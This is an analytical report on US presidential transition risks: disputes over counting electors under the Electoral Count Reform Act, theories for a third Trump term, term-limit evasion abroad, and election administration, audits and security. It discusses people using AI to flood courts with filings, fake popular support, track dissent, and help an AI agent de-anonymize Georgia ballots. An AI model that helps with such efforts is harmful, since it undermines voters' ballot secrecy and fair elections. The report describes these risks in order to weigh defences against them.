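A governor who certified B's electors there would raise B's total to 281. Congress could reject the false certificate, but the 19 electors would then drop out of the count, and B would still win with 262. Congress could not award them to A, because the ECRA allows it to count only electors named in a valid certificate. To win them, A would need a court order before the electors met. On this reading of the text, one dishonest governor in a decisive state is more dangerous than a compliant vice president.

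The outcome is less certain when a certificate arrives a few days late without a court order. The Congressional Research Service treats the deadline as a condition of lawful certification, so members of Congress could object that the electors were not lawfully certified. Rejecting the electors' votes would still take majorities in both chambers, and the chambers could instead overlook the delay.

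Defenders of the law can reply that these scenarios require a governor to break a clear duty and several courts to fail. Judges acted quickly in 2020, and an incumbent president cannot dismiss a governor. The protection is good if a governor announces a refusal early, because candidates can immediately sue in state court, but it is weaker if the governor waits until the last day.

### What "regularly given" means

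The ECRA does not define the phrase "regularly given", which comes from the 1887 law. In *Electoral Votes Regularly Given* (2021), Muller argued that the phrase means "cast pursuant to law" and covers only what happens after a state has appointed its electors. According to the election scholar Richard Pildes, a vote would not be regularly given if, for example, the elector cast it in the wrong place or under duress.

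Members of both parties have used the phrase much more loosely. In 2005, Democrats complained about long lines at Ohio's polling places and provisional ballots that officials had denied to voters. In 2021, Republicans objected to a voter registration deadline that a court had extended in Arizona and to the use of drop boxes in Pennsylvania. All of this happened before the states appointed their electors, so on Muller's reading none of it was a proper reason to reject electoral votes.

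Pildes argues that the ECRA now rules out such objections. The text supports him, because it makes the governor's certificate conclusive about who the electors are, and that rule would be pointless if members could reject the same electors over how the state ran its election. But members of Congress decide for themselves whether an objection fits the phrase, so the signature threshold and the need for majorities in both chambers protect the count more reliably than the definition does.

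### Can one Congress bind the next?

Some scholars doubt that Congress can pass a law controlling how a later Congress counts electoral votes. Kesavan (2002), in *Is the Electoral Count Act Unconstitutional?*, argued that the central section of the 1887 law was invalid. Eastman made a similar claim in his memos about the 2020 election and repeated it about the ECRA in 2024. Other critics think such a law interferes with Congress's authority over its own procedures. The Constitution gives little guidance on disputed votes. Joseph Story, an early Supreme Court justice quoted by the Cato Institute, thought people had "taken for granted, that no question could ever arise".

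Schwartztol replies that the duty to count votes implies a power to decide which are valid, and that the Constitution lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for using its powers. Congress first legislated in 1792 on how states should send in their electoral votes, and every Congress that has counted votes since the 1888 election has treated the 1887 law or its successor as binding. Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, offered another defense in testimony to the Senate Rules Committee, basing the reform on Congress's power to enforce due process under the Fourteenth Amendment.

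Schwartztol's argument about timing is the most practical. Since the Twentieth Amendment, a new Congress has taken office on January 3, after the states have appointed their electors and the electors have voted. If that Congress could write new rules at that point, no state could know in advance what it had to do to have its electoral votes counted.

The argument that Congress had the authority to pass the ECRA is convincing, but it is harder to say who could make a later Congress obey the law. Before each count, the House and Senate routinely adopt a joint plan that largely restates it. If majorities in both chambers instead adopted rules that departed from the law, the minority could protest but not outvote them.

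A court can order a governor to issue or correct a certificate, but the ECRA does not provide for judicial review of the count itself. Muller notes that a federal court might stay out of some disputes because Congress has its own remedy, which is to refuse votes. In the last days of 2020, Representative Louie Gohmert and Arizona's would-be Trump electors asked a federal court to declare that the vice president could choose which votes to count. The judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and an appeals court agreed the next day. Judges might be more willing to decide which candidate had lawfully become president than to order Congress to vote again, but they would have only two weeks before the term ended.

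### Who will count the votes in January 2029

All 435 representatives and about a third of the senators at the next count will have won their seats in the same November election as the president. They take office three days before Congress counts the electors' votes. Each chamber can decide who won a disputed seat, because Article I, section 5 of the Constitution makes it "the Judge of the Elections, Returns and Qualifications of its own Members".

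A majority that refused to seat opponents could change the outcome of a vote on an objection. It would also make objecting slightly easier, because the ECRA requires signatures from a fifth of the members "duly chosen and sworn", and there would be fewer such members. The effect could be greatest in a contingent election, where excluding one representative might change how a state votes. A state whose only representative was excluded would lose its vote.

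Before the 2026 midterms, some Democrats feared that Republicans would try this when the new House meets on January 3, 2027. *How the US House could overturn the midterm election results* (Shutt, 2026) raised the possibility in September. In October, the *New York Times* reported that some lawmakers and commentators thought Trump might urge Republicans in Congress to refuse to seat elected Democrats. Many legal scholars considered the chance "vanishingly remote", according to the excerpt in Political Wire's *Could the GOP Refuse to Seat Democrats?* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson called the idea "absurd" and promised to act "by the book" (Note, 2026, *Mike Johnson*).

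So far the scholars look right. Trump said after the election that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, and Johnson said that "we'll administer the oath to everybody", according to America 2.0's *120th Congress* (2026), a website that tracks the handover. However, the Justice Department sued to block certification of Alaska's Senate race. A judge dismissed the case on November 1 because the department lacked standing, and the department was appealing a few days later.

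The size of the Democrats' victory also made a refusal much less practical. They won at least 258 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026), which leaves at most 177 for everyone else. Denying them a majority would mean excluding at least 81 elected members, whereas in a House split 218 to 217, one disputed seat could be enough.

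Representatives elected in 2026 will face voters again before the next presidential count in January 2029, but senators elected in 2026 will still be in office. Democrats will have at least 54 Senate seats in the new Congress. To reject a Democratic victory in 2029, Republicans would have to win back both chambers in 2028. If Democrats kept both chambers, they could sustain an objection to a Republican victory, and Republicans would have no further vote under the ECRA to stop them.

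### Lawsuits and objections written by AI

AI could make the legal paperwork for a disputed count much cheaper. Chesebro's plan to keep a lawsuit going in every contested state needed lawyers to write and argue the cases, and Trump's campaign had trouble keeping its lawyers. A language model can draft complaints and motions for many states in a day, as well as objections for members of Congress to sign. Using AI to contest a presidential count is still a forecast, since nobody objected in 2025.

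Filing large numbers of lawsuits or objections is less useful under the ECRA than it would have been in 2020. Unresolved lawsuits no longer keep a state's result open. Objections must state their grounds "clearly and concisely, without argument", and members debate all the objections to one state in the same two hours, however many there are.

The days between the certificate deadline and the electors' vote are more vulnerable to disruption. A large number of plausible filings written with AI in several states could take up so much of judges' time that a lawsuit with merit might not get a ruling before the electors meet. Election officials and opposing lawyers could use the same software to answer the filings, but judges would still have to read enough of them to tell serious claims from worthless ones.

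Even a well-drafted objection needs the signatures of 20 senators and 87 representatives. If everyone votes, sustaining it takes 218 representatives and normally 51 senators. AI could help an incumbent pressure those members, for instance by sending each of them thousands of personal messages like the ones Michigan's Mike Shirkey received in 2020, but it can't vote in their place.

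## The two-term limit and the arguments for a third term

The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being "elected to the office of the President more than twice". President Trump won in 2016 and 2024, so he cannot lawfully be elected again in 2028. He has sometimes accepted this and sometimes claimed a right to run, and lawyers and supporters have suggested several ways around the limit. The suggestions with the best legal arguments would return him to office without his being elected president, but they depend on the person who is elected giving up the office.

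### The rule and where it came from

The original Constitution did not limit how many terms a president could serve. Delegates to the 1787 convention at one point approved a single seven-year term, then settled on four years with no bar on re-election. Gouverneur Morris, a Pennsylvania delegate, thought that a president who could not run again would care less about public esteem and be tempted to get rich, according to Peabody and Gant's *The Twice and Future President* (1999). He also suspected that a limit would give way in a crisis.

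George Washington stepped down after two terms in 1797, and his example became a custom. Ulysses Grant tried for a third term in 1880 but lost the Republican nomination on the 36th ballot, and Theodore Roosevelt lost as a third-party candidate in 1912, as Osborne (2026) recounts in *Can a US president run for a third term?* Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom by winning four elections, from 1932 to 1944, and died a few months into his fourth term. Congress proposed the Twenty-Second Amendment in 1947, and the states ratified it in 1951.

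The amendment also limits anyone who has served more than two years of another president's term to winning one presidential election. A vice president who took over before January 20, 2027, the midpoint of the current term, and served out the term could be elected president only once. A vice president who took over after that date could be elected twice and serve for almost ten years.

An early House draft would have made former two-term presidents "ineligible to hold the office of President", according to Justia's *Twenty-Second Amendment of the US Constitution*. Congress replaced that wording with a ban on being elected. The record does not make clear what the change meant. The House allowed only two hours of debate, and Peabody and Gant found that members used "service", "terms" and "tenure" interchangeably. Most of the proposed loopholes rely on this change.

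### Returning as vice president

Bruce Peabody, a political scientist, and Scott Gant, a lawyer, wrote their article as Bill Clinton neared the end of his second term. They argued that the amendment stops a twice-elected president from being elected again but not from serving again, and described six ways to reach the office without winning a presidential election. In the best known, the former president runs for vice president and takes over when the new president resigns. Peabody later told Wake Up To Politics, for its article *How Trump Could Try to Serve a Third Term*, that "there's lots of other ways that a person can become president".

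The main obstacle is the last sentence of the Twelfth Amendment, which says that no one "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" can be vice president. Peabody and Gant gave three answers. The sentence may refer only to the rules on age, citizenship and residence, which were the only eligibility rules when the states ratified the amendment in 1804. It might also apply only to a vice president who would become president, and not to one who would temporarily act as president. Their main answer was that a twice-elected president is still eligible for the office, because the Twenty-Second Amendment only prohibits electing them again.

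Critics reply that "electable" is a long-standing meaning of "eligible". On that reading, someone who cannot be elected president is ineligible, and so cannot be elected vice president either. The Twenty-Second Amendment also contains a temporary exception that allowed whoever was "holding the office of President" or acting as president when it took effect to finish the term. That exception would have been unnecessary if the amendment restricted only elections. Critics also object that the loophole would defeat the amendment's purpose, since a popular leader could return every four years behind a new running mate. The UnPopulist's *Nice Try, President Trump, But There Is No Third-Term Presidential Loophole* concludes that the best reading of the Constitution rules out a third term, but accepts that lawyers had debated the question seriously for years.

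The critics have the better argument, but no court has ruled on it. Peabody and Gant found no reported decision that depended on the meaning of the Twenty-Second Amendment.

The scheme would also be risky for the person it was meant to help. The ticket's presidential candidate would become president on January 20 with no legal duty to resign, and could stay for four years and give the vice president nothing to do. A president could instead nominate a former president to fill a vacant vice presidency under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. That avoids an election, which weakens the argument about "electable", but requires a majority vote in both the House and the Senate.

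### Returning through the House

The Speaker of the House is next in line for the presidency after the vice president. Every Speaker has been a member of the House, but the Constitution does not expressly require this. A House majority might therefore elect a former president as Speaker, and the new president and vice president could then resign.

The Twelfth Amendment's last sentence doesn't mention the Speaker, and Justia notes that neither amendment addresses whether a former two-term president could return to office through the speakership. But the succession statute applies only to officers "eligible to the office of President under the Constitution", so the dispute over what "eligible" means applies here too. The plan also requires the newly elected president and vice president to resign.

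In Peabody and Gant's sixth scenario, the House "chooses" a former president in a contingent election, and they suggested that choosing might not count as electing. They expected readers to find this scenario the most legally doubtful. Article II is a good reason to doubt it, because it provides that the president shall "be elected, as follows", and the procedure it originally set out included a choice by the House when the electors did not produce a winner.

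### The claim that only consecutive terms count

Trump's two terms are four years apart, and some supporters argue that the limit applies only to consecutive terms. *The Case for the Third Term*, an anonymous online essay, describes a nonconsecutive third term as the law's "original design". The best version of the argument is that Congress was reacting to Franklin Roosevelt, who had held power without a break. In 1912, Theodore Roosevelt made a similar claim about his own interrupted time in office.

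But the word "consecutive" does not appear in the amendment. Grover Cleveland had won nonconsecutive terms in 1884 and 1892, so the members of Congress who wrote the limit knew a president could return after leaving office. *No Third Term* (Vyas, 2026) finds that the amendment's history also rules out the claim that only consecutive terms count. In a 1997 case about California's legislative term limits, a federal appeals court remarked that there was "no confusion" that the presidential limit lasts for life.

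Some scholars think a limit on consecutive terms would be wiser. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that presidents are more likely to leave if they may come back later, and that a required break gives their rivals time to recover. This is a case for changing the amendment, but such a change would not help Trump in 2028, because a term starting in January 2029 would directly follow his current one.

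### Changing the amendment

In January 2025 Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a resolution to amend the Constitution so that a president could be elected three times. It excludes anyone who has been elected to two consecutive terms, so it would allow Trump to run again but not Bill Clinton, George W. Bush or Barack Obama. By adding a rule about consecutive terms, Ogles implicitly conceded that the Twenty-second Amendment has none.

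An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. It must then be ratified by 38 states, so 13 states could block it by not ratifying it. Ogles's resolution expires with the current Congress on January 3, 2027. Republicans will have at most 177 seats in the new House, so a similar proposal would need at least 113 Democratic votes. The states can also call a convention to propose amendments, but 38 states would still have to ratify any amendment it proposed.

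### Running anyway

Peabody and Gant noted that nothing in the Constitution appears to stop a twice-elected president from running for a third term. Someone else would therefore have to enforce the two-term limit, and several people would have the chance to do so.

The party would be the first check on a third-term bid. *Trump's Third Term* (Voices of the Atoll and Mehlhorn, 2026) predicts that Trump would seek the Republican nomination in early 2028 after declaring every other candidate unacceptable. Party leaders could refuse to consider him, but primary voters choose most of the delegates, and judges are reluctant to interfere in a party's choice of nominee.

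State election officials decide which names go on the ballot. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld Colorado's refusal to list a naturalized citizen who wanted to run for president. Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the decision and now sits on the Supreme Court, held that a state may exclude candidates whom the Constitution bars from taking office.

Trump's lawyers would probably answer with *Trump v. Anderson*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Colorado from removing him from the ballot over the January 6 attack. The justices held that states cannot enforce the Fourteenth Amendment's ban on insurrectionists against candidates for federal office. They relied on that amendment's history and the role it gives Congress, and did not decide whether states may enforce the age, citizenship or two-term rules.

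The justices also worried that states would reach conflicting conclusions about the same candidate. The Bulwark points out that this is much less of a problem with the two-term limit, because officials only have to check whether the candidate has already won twice. Officials could still disagree about their own powers, and some might list the candidate out of loyalty.

Keeping a candidate off the ballot matters only in states that the candidate might otherwise win. Trump won 312 electors in 2024. If Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which together have 44 electors, had kept him off the ballot, he would probably have finished with 268, two short of a majority.

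A rival candidate would have the clearest right to sue in federal court, since an ineligible opponent takes away votes. Ordinary voters would probably do better in state courts, which often have looser rules about who may bring a case. Colorado voters started the *Anderson* litigation in state court. A judge would probably dismiss a lawsuit now as premature because Trump is not a candidate, but that would change once he filed for a primary, perhaps in late 2027. Courts can then move quickly, as the Supreme Court did when it decided *Anderson* less than eleven weeks after Colorado's highest court ruled.

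If the candidate won in November, electors could refuse to vote for him, although some states would replace them. Majorities in both chambers of Congress could reject his electoral votes in January. If a president-elect has "failed to qualify" by January 20, the Twentieth Amendment makes the vice president-elect acting president, so the candidate's running mate would benefit from a ruling against him.

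The two-term limit is easiest to enforce before states print their ballots. If it isn't enforced by then, each group that could enforce it might leave the decision to the next, until members of Congress have to choose between following the Constitution and accepting a candidate whom a majority of electors just supported.

### What Trump has said

In March 2025 Trump told NBC News that he was not joking about a third term and that there were "methods" for getting one, according to ABC News' *Trump still teases a third presidential run* (2026). He agreed that one method was for JD Vance to run for president with Trump as his running mate, then step aside. In May he told NBC that he would be a two-term president. In October 2025 he said that the law would allow the vice-presidential plan but ruled it out as "too cute". He also told a Cabinet meeting that year that someone else would be the Republican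 nominee in 2028.

Trump returned to the subject in the summer of 2026. On July 22 he told a Georgia audience he was there to announce his candidacy, then added, "I'm only kidding." Two days later, at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner, he wore a "Trump 2028" cap and announced that he would run for "a fourth term", counting the 2020 election as a win. On August 11 he told a reporter, "I'd love to run, but the law is very strong." He did not answer when asked whether that meant no, according to Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026). That weekend his Truth Social account posted a picture of him in the cap with the words "We are going to win".

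On October 22, at a rally in Iowa, Trump claimed that Democrats had cheated him in 2020 and concluded, "So I think I have the right to run again." In the same speech, he called the amendment "quite concise" and admitted, "There's not a lot of wiggle room", as von Lehe (2026) reported in *Trump Floats Desperate Bid to Cling On to Power*. His argument would fail even if he were right about 2020, because he would then have won three elections instead of two. Just before the midterms, he said on a podcast that he would love to run "but the language is very exacting", according to Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*.

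### A joke, a tactic or a plan

Supporters say that Trump is teasing Democrats when he talks about a third term, and he has often said so himself. Michael Gerhardt, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, thinks Trump is "just messing with people" and likes to distract them. Trump also has a practical reason to keep raising the subject, because a president who might stay is harder for his own party to ignore. Roll Call's *Trump tries to shrug off opponents’ rush to define him* (2026) described opponents already calling him a lame duck in August. One professor told Roll Call that Franklin Roosevelt's hedging about a third term before the 1940 election had kept other Democrats "frozen".

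Trump also talked often in August about life after the White House, predicting that he would be "sitting home" while his successor took credit for his work. Betting markets that month put his chance of being the 2028 Republican nominee at about 2 percent, down from more than 6 percent the year before.

People who take talk of a third term seriously point out that Trump has never clearly ruled out running. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, said in June 2026, "We're working on it", and said he expected to have "a couple of alternatives". Voices of the Atoll and Mehlhorn argue that Trump may not want to give up the power and legal immunity of the office, and that Republicans avoid confronting him because they assume he will soon be gone. He has also tried to stay in office after losing an election, which no other president has done.

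Brian Kalt, a law professor at Michigan State University, told the Associated Press that Trump's contradictory statements let him claim later either that he had always meant to leave or that he had never promised to. The public evidence suggests that the talk of a third term is more likely a tactic than a plan. Even as a tactic, it gets supporters used to the idea and discourages other Republicans from starting campaigns that would make a third run harder.

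### How presidents elsewhere have stayed

Many presidents in other countries have tried to stay in office past their term limits. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's final permitted term was due to end between 2000 and mid-2018. They counted 60 attempts to get around the limit, of which 40 succeeded. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final term tried, or about half excluding the strongest democracies.

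| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the old president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents openly ignored the constitution. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election.

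Resistance defeated 12 of the 15 failed amendments, and it often came from people the president had expected to support the change. In Malawi in 2002, a proposal to abolish the limit fell three votes short in parliament after eight members of the president's party campaigned against it. Protesters in Burkina Faso burned the parliament building in 2014, and the army then forced President Blaise Compaoré to resign. In Paraguay in 2017, opposition parties, journalists and the Catholic Church joined protests that persuaded President Horacio Cartes to give up the attempt.

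Courts helped much less. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped an attempt, by blocking a third term for Álvaro Uribe. Courts played some part in 30 percent of the successful evasions, usually by approving the president's legal theory.

These success rates don't apply directly to the United States. Presidents who expect to fail usually don't try, so the ones in the table were unusually strong or confident, and many had more control over their legislatures and judges than a US president does. The most common method, amending the constitution, is also nearly impossible under US rules. The findings on courts are still a warning, because the vice-presidential route would need judges to accept a clever interpretation of an explicit limit.

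Installing a controllable successor is the only method that US law does not forbid. An incumbent can endorse an ally and keep influencing the party after leaving. Vladimir Putin did this in Russia with Dmitry Medvedev, but four of the six presidents who tried it failed. A new US president would also control the staff, the budget and the armed forces.

Versteeg and colleagues did not count jokes as attempts, citing Trump's early ones as an example. For informal proposals, they looked for concrete steps by the president and for serious public unrest. Filing for a primary or asking a court to approve a candidacy would be a concrete step.

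### What AI could change

AI changes little about the legal position. A language model can write a polished brief for any of these theories, but lawyers have had the arguments since 1999, and the hard part is persuading judges and officials to accept them. An incumbent could use AI to prepare ballot filings and appeals for every state at once, but challengers could do the same, and the fact at issue, whether the candidate has already won twice, is easy to check.

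AI could more plausibly affect public support. Before Rwanda's parliament let President Paul Kagame stay on, 3.6 million people signed petitions asking for the change, and he presented himself as reluctantly accepting. An incumbent could use AI-written messages and fake accounts to make a third term look popular, much as Trump already cites polls and chanting crowds. Researchers have run experiments to test how far such messages actually change people's minds.

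AI might also weaken the resistance that has stopped presidents elsewhere from evading term limits. People under authoritarian governments hide their opinions, which is partly why some of these presidents misjudged how unpopular they were and failed. Software that analyzed private messages or online posts could show an incumbent where opposition was growing and whom to pressure first. Opponents could use similar tools to organize. These are predictions, and the cases that Versteeg and colleagues studied offer no evidence either way because they ended in 2018, before generative models were in wide use.

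## How elections are run in more than 10,000 local jurisdictions

An incumbent who can lawfully run again, or who wants an ally to win, might try to change the vote count, which would mean interfering with local government. The United States has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025). The smallest are towns with a few hundred registered voters, and the largest has over 5 million. The commission, a federal agency, advises election offices but has no power to regulate them.

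### Who does what

Each state has a chief election official. This is the secretary of state in 37 states and the lieutenant governor in three, according to *Election Administration & Security*, a page by the National Association of Secretaries of State. The official's office often maintains the voter registration database, trains local officials and advises on testing machines, according to Ballotpedia's *Who runs elections in the United States?*

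Local offices, usually at county level, do most of the practical work of running elections. A single official runs them in 15 states, a county board runs them in seven, and 26 states use a mixture, according to the National Association of Counties' *Election Administration Resource Hub*. The Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Report* (2025) found that more than 770,000 poll workers helped with the 2024 general election and that most were at least 61 years old.

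Canvassers check the totals after the polls close. In many places they belong to the board that runs the election, and in others they form a separate body. Critics say local control leads to mismanagement and uneven application of the law, according to *Election Administration at State and Local Levels*, a guide from the National Conference of State Legislatures.

### Following one ballot

A ballot passes through several people's hands on its way to the certified result, and each stage leaves a record.

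| Stage | Who handles it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Local office and state database | Application and database entry |
| Check-in, or return of a mail ballot | Poll workers or office staff | Poll book entry or ballot envelope |
| Voting and scanning | The voter and a scanner | Paper ballot and the scanner's reading of it |
| Close of polls | Poll workers | Machine totals and custody log |
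| Canvass | Canvassers | Comparison of voters, ballots and totals |
| Audit | Local or state officials | Results of the check against paper |
| Certification | County, then state | Signed official result |

The records make tampering harder because officials can compare them. If someone added votes to a scanner's memory, the total might exceed the number of voters who had checked in. If someone altered the totals on a county website, those totals would no longer match the machines'. Federal law requires officials to keep ballots for 22 months, and every state allows observers, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026).

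The paper ballot is the most useful of these records. Voters in most states either mark one by hand or use a touchscreen device that prints their choices (Votebeat 2025). In 2016 about a quarter of votes had no paper record. The Bipartisan Policy Center expected 96 percent of voters in 2026 to have a paper record, and the actual share may have been closer to 99 percent. By January 2026 only Louisiana still used machines without a paper trail that voters could check (Sherman 2026), and it casts a little over 1 percent of the national vote.

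### How a sample can confirm a result

A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of randomly drawn paper ballots. Officials keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and if it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full hand count when the reported winner lost. With a limit of 10 percent, the audit has at least a 90 percent chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

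Lindeman and Stark (2012) give a formula for the most efficient version, a comparison audit, in which officials compare each sampled ballot with the machine's reading of it. At a 10 percent risk limit, they can stop after n ballots if:

n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (o1 + 5 × o2 − 0.6 × u1 − 4.4 × u2)) ÷ m

Here m is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. The o terms count errors that made the lead look too large, by one vote (o1) or two (o2). For example, a machine that recorded a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner overstated the lead by two votes. The u terms count errors that made the lead look too small.

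| Errors in the sample | Ballots needed at a 10% margin | Ballots needed at a 1% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 480 |
| One that overstated the lead by one vote | 62 | 620 |
| One that overstated the lead by two votes | 118 | 1,180 |

The number 4.8 comes from calculating the chance that a random sample misses every misread ballot. If the reported lead is 10 percent of ballots but the winner really lost, the machines must have misread at least 5 percent of ballots, because each misread ballot can inflate the lead by at most two votes. The chance of drawing 48 ballots at random and missing all the misread ones is then at most 0.95 multiplied by itself 48 times, or about 8.5 percent, which is below the limit. With a 1 percent lead, the machines must have misread at least one ballot in 200, and about the same chance requires 480 draws.

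The sample size for a comparison audit depends on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the state, so 480 ballots can be enough for millions of votes. But this type of audit needs equipment that records how it read each ballot. Without those records, officials can use a ballot-polling audit, which samples paper ballots the way an opinion poll samples voters and needs a much larger sample in a close race. According to *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020), the standard method would have needed 1,520 ballots for Iowa's 10-point margin in 2016 and 96,608 for Florida's 1.2-point margin to have a 90 percent chance of finishing in one round. The ATHENA method roughly halves both numbers.

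An audit's reliability depends on the paper ballots it examines. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody has altered, added or removed ballots. Ballots printed by a touchscreen are weaker evidence than hand-marked ones, because voters may not check the printout. Townsend (2026), in *How Secure Are US Elections?*, also criticized ballots that store votes in QR codes, which voters can't read. An audit of the printed text can catch a QR code that doesn't match it, but can't catch a wrong name that the device printed and the voter didn't notice.

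State laws on post-election audits vary widely, and there is no national standard. Fewer than 25 states required audits in 2008 and 44 did in 2020, according to MIT Election Lab. The National Conference of State Legislatures now lists audit laws in all 50 states. California counts the ballots in 1 percent of precincts by hand and Arizona in at least 2 percent, according to Verified Voting's *Audit Law Database*. Counting a fixed percentage is more work than necessary in a landslide and may not be enough in a very close race. At the start of 2023 only three states required risk-limiting audits, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Election Administration Legislation 2023*. Since July 2024 Georgia has required these audits before certification, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

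### Georgia's hand count in 2020

Georgia's hand count of the presidential race, which Brad Raffensperger's office had finished before Trump's phone call in January 2021, began as a risk-limiting audit. Raffensperger chose that race for the state's first statewide audit in November 2020. Biden led by about a quarter of a percentage point, and scaling up the Florida figure suggests a ballot-polling audit would have needed more than 2 million ballots. Officials decided to count every ballot instead.

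Workers in 159 counties counted about 5 million ballots by hand in less than a week. A few counties found a total of several thousand ballots missing from their original counts. Adding them reduced Biden's lead but did not change the winner. A later machine recount, which Trump had requested, put Biden's final margin at 11,779 votes.

The hand count was strong evidence against the claim that machines had switched votes, because a hacked scanner cannot change marks on paper. It could not test Trump's other claim, that thousands of ineligible people had voted, because ballots do not carry voters' names. Testing that claim requires registration and check-in records.

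Newer methods could make such audits much cheaper. Georgia's 2022 audit examined more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) calculated that a more efficient design would have needed about 1,300.

### Three states and 43,000 votes

The usual argument for local control is that it keeps anyone from rigging a national election from one place. NCSL's guide says that spreading out responsibility makes this "extremely difficult, if not impossible". An attacker would face different machines, ballots and procedures in thousands of offices, with staff from both parties watching.

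But a few states can decide a presidential election. In 2020, the certified margins in Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin added up to fewer than 43,000 votes.

| State | Biden's margin | Share of the vote | Votes to switch | Ballots for a comparison audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 11,779 | 0.24% | 5,890 | About 2,000 |
| Arizona | 10,457 | 0.31% | 5,229 | About 1,600 |
| Wisconsin | 20,682 | 0.63% | 10,342 | About 800 |
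| Total | 42,918 | | 21,461 | About 4,400 |

Switching a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so switching 21,461 votes would have given Trump all three states. That would have forced a contingent election in the House, where Republicans controlled most state delegations. The attacker would not have needed to interfere in thousands of jurisdictions. Arizona, for example, has only 15 counties, and about three-fifths of its votes came from Maricopa County.

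But an attacker would have to choose targets before the election, without knowing which states would be decisive or what the margins would be. Switching too few votes wouldn't change the outcome, and switching too many would produce results that didn't fit the polls or the results in neighboring counties. Very close results also prompt recounts, which Arizona now requires when the margin is half a percentage point or less.

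The small samples in the last column of the table are a better reason for confidence than the number of election offices. With suitable equipment and no errors in the samples, officials could have confirmed all three results by examining about 4,400 ballots. Having thousands of separate offices makes a nationwide attack difficult, but it protects much less against an attack on a few decisive places. Security in those places depends on paper ballots and on someone checking them before certification.

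Jurisdictions are also less independent than their number suggests, because many buy equipment from the same companies. The largest vendors in 2019 were Election Systems & Software, Dominion Voting Systems and Hart InterCivic, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Georgia bought one Dominion system for the whole state that year. Dominion has since released several software updates, but Georgia has never installed one statewide. Officials estimated that doing so would cost $15 million. After the 2020 election, local officials in Georgia let technicians hired by Trump's allies copy the state's election software.

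Statewide registration databases are another shared weakness, since one break-in could affect voters in every county. Russian hackers tried to get into several in 2016. Paper ballots don't protect against this kind of attack, because an audit checks only the ballots people cast and can't detect a voter who went home without voting.

### What AI-assisted hacking could change

AI has already made it easier to exploit a weakness in voting equipment. *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (Springer, August 2026) describes an attack on ballot secrecy in Georgia that used a $20 AI agent and public records. Springer, a Princeton mathematician with no background in security, pointed the agent at a flaw that researchers had published in 2022. Within hours, the agent had worked out the order in which voters cast about 1.5 million ballots in the May primary. AJC (2026) reported that Springer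 used further public records to identify "with fair certainty" how more than 2,200 people in two counties had voted.

The experiment changed no votes and did not cast doubt on any result. Gabriel Sterling of the Georgia secretary of state's office said matching voters to ballots still involved a fair amount of guessing, and that removing some of the data from public view should make such matching impossible. But 21 states use the affected scanners. A corrected version of the software has existed since March 2023. An incumbent with a list of how people had voted could reward or punish them, and some people might change their votes just because they believed such a list existed.

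Georgia's officials had left the flaw in Springer's experiment unfixed for years, partly because they considered it too complicated for anyone to exploit. The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) argued in April that AI changes the scale of hacking but not its nature, because human experts could have found the same flaws. That may be true, but the change in scale still matters where security depends on a shortage of experts, as it partly did in Georgia.

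Registration databases and election websites are the most exposed systems because they are online. An attacker who deleted or altered registrations in selected neighborhoods could cause long lines and force many people to use provisional ballots. Most states now use multifactor authentication, monitor their networks and keep backups, according to the Brennan Center, and states require emergency supplies such as paper poll books. These measures make lasting damage less likely, but some voters facing long lines would still leave without voting. Faulty data matching can cause similar harm.

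False totals on a results website would be easier to correct, because the canvass relies on the original records. The political danger is that an incumbent could declare victory based on the false totals and then treat the correction as evidence of fraud, much as Trump treated the late counting of mail ballots in 2020.

Changing the certified count is much harder. An attacker would need to reach machines that officials normally keep off the internet and avoid detection in the tests that every state runs before an election. Anyone who compared enough of the results with the paper ballots could still discover the change. AI could help write the malicious software, but someone with physical access would have to alter the ballots in locked storage, and the custody records might expose them.

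The attacks reported during the 2026 midterms were modest. In Washington State, a surge of traffic temporarily took down an online map of ballot drop boxes, according to KIRO 7's *WA midterm election 2026* (2026). Flooding a website with traffic is an old technique that does not need AI. *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes other, unsuccessful attempts on Election Day. In October, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that criminals could use AI to write more convincing emails to trick election officials into revealing their passwords, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026).

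Defenders have the same tools. *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that experts had used AI to find a bug in a logistics system belonging to an election information group. Local offices may struggle to fix the bugs these tools find. The federal government spent over $1 billion on election technology between 2018 and 2024 but has since withdrawn much of its security support. In response to the cuts, 75 percent of local officials told the Brennan Center that their state or local government had not provided extra resources to make up for them.

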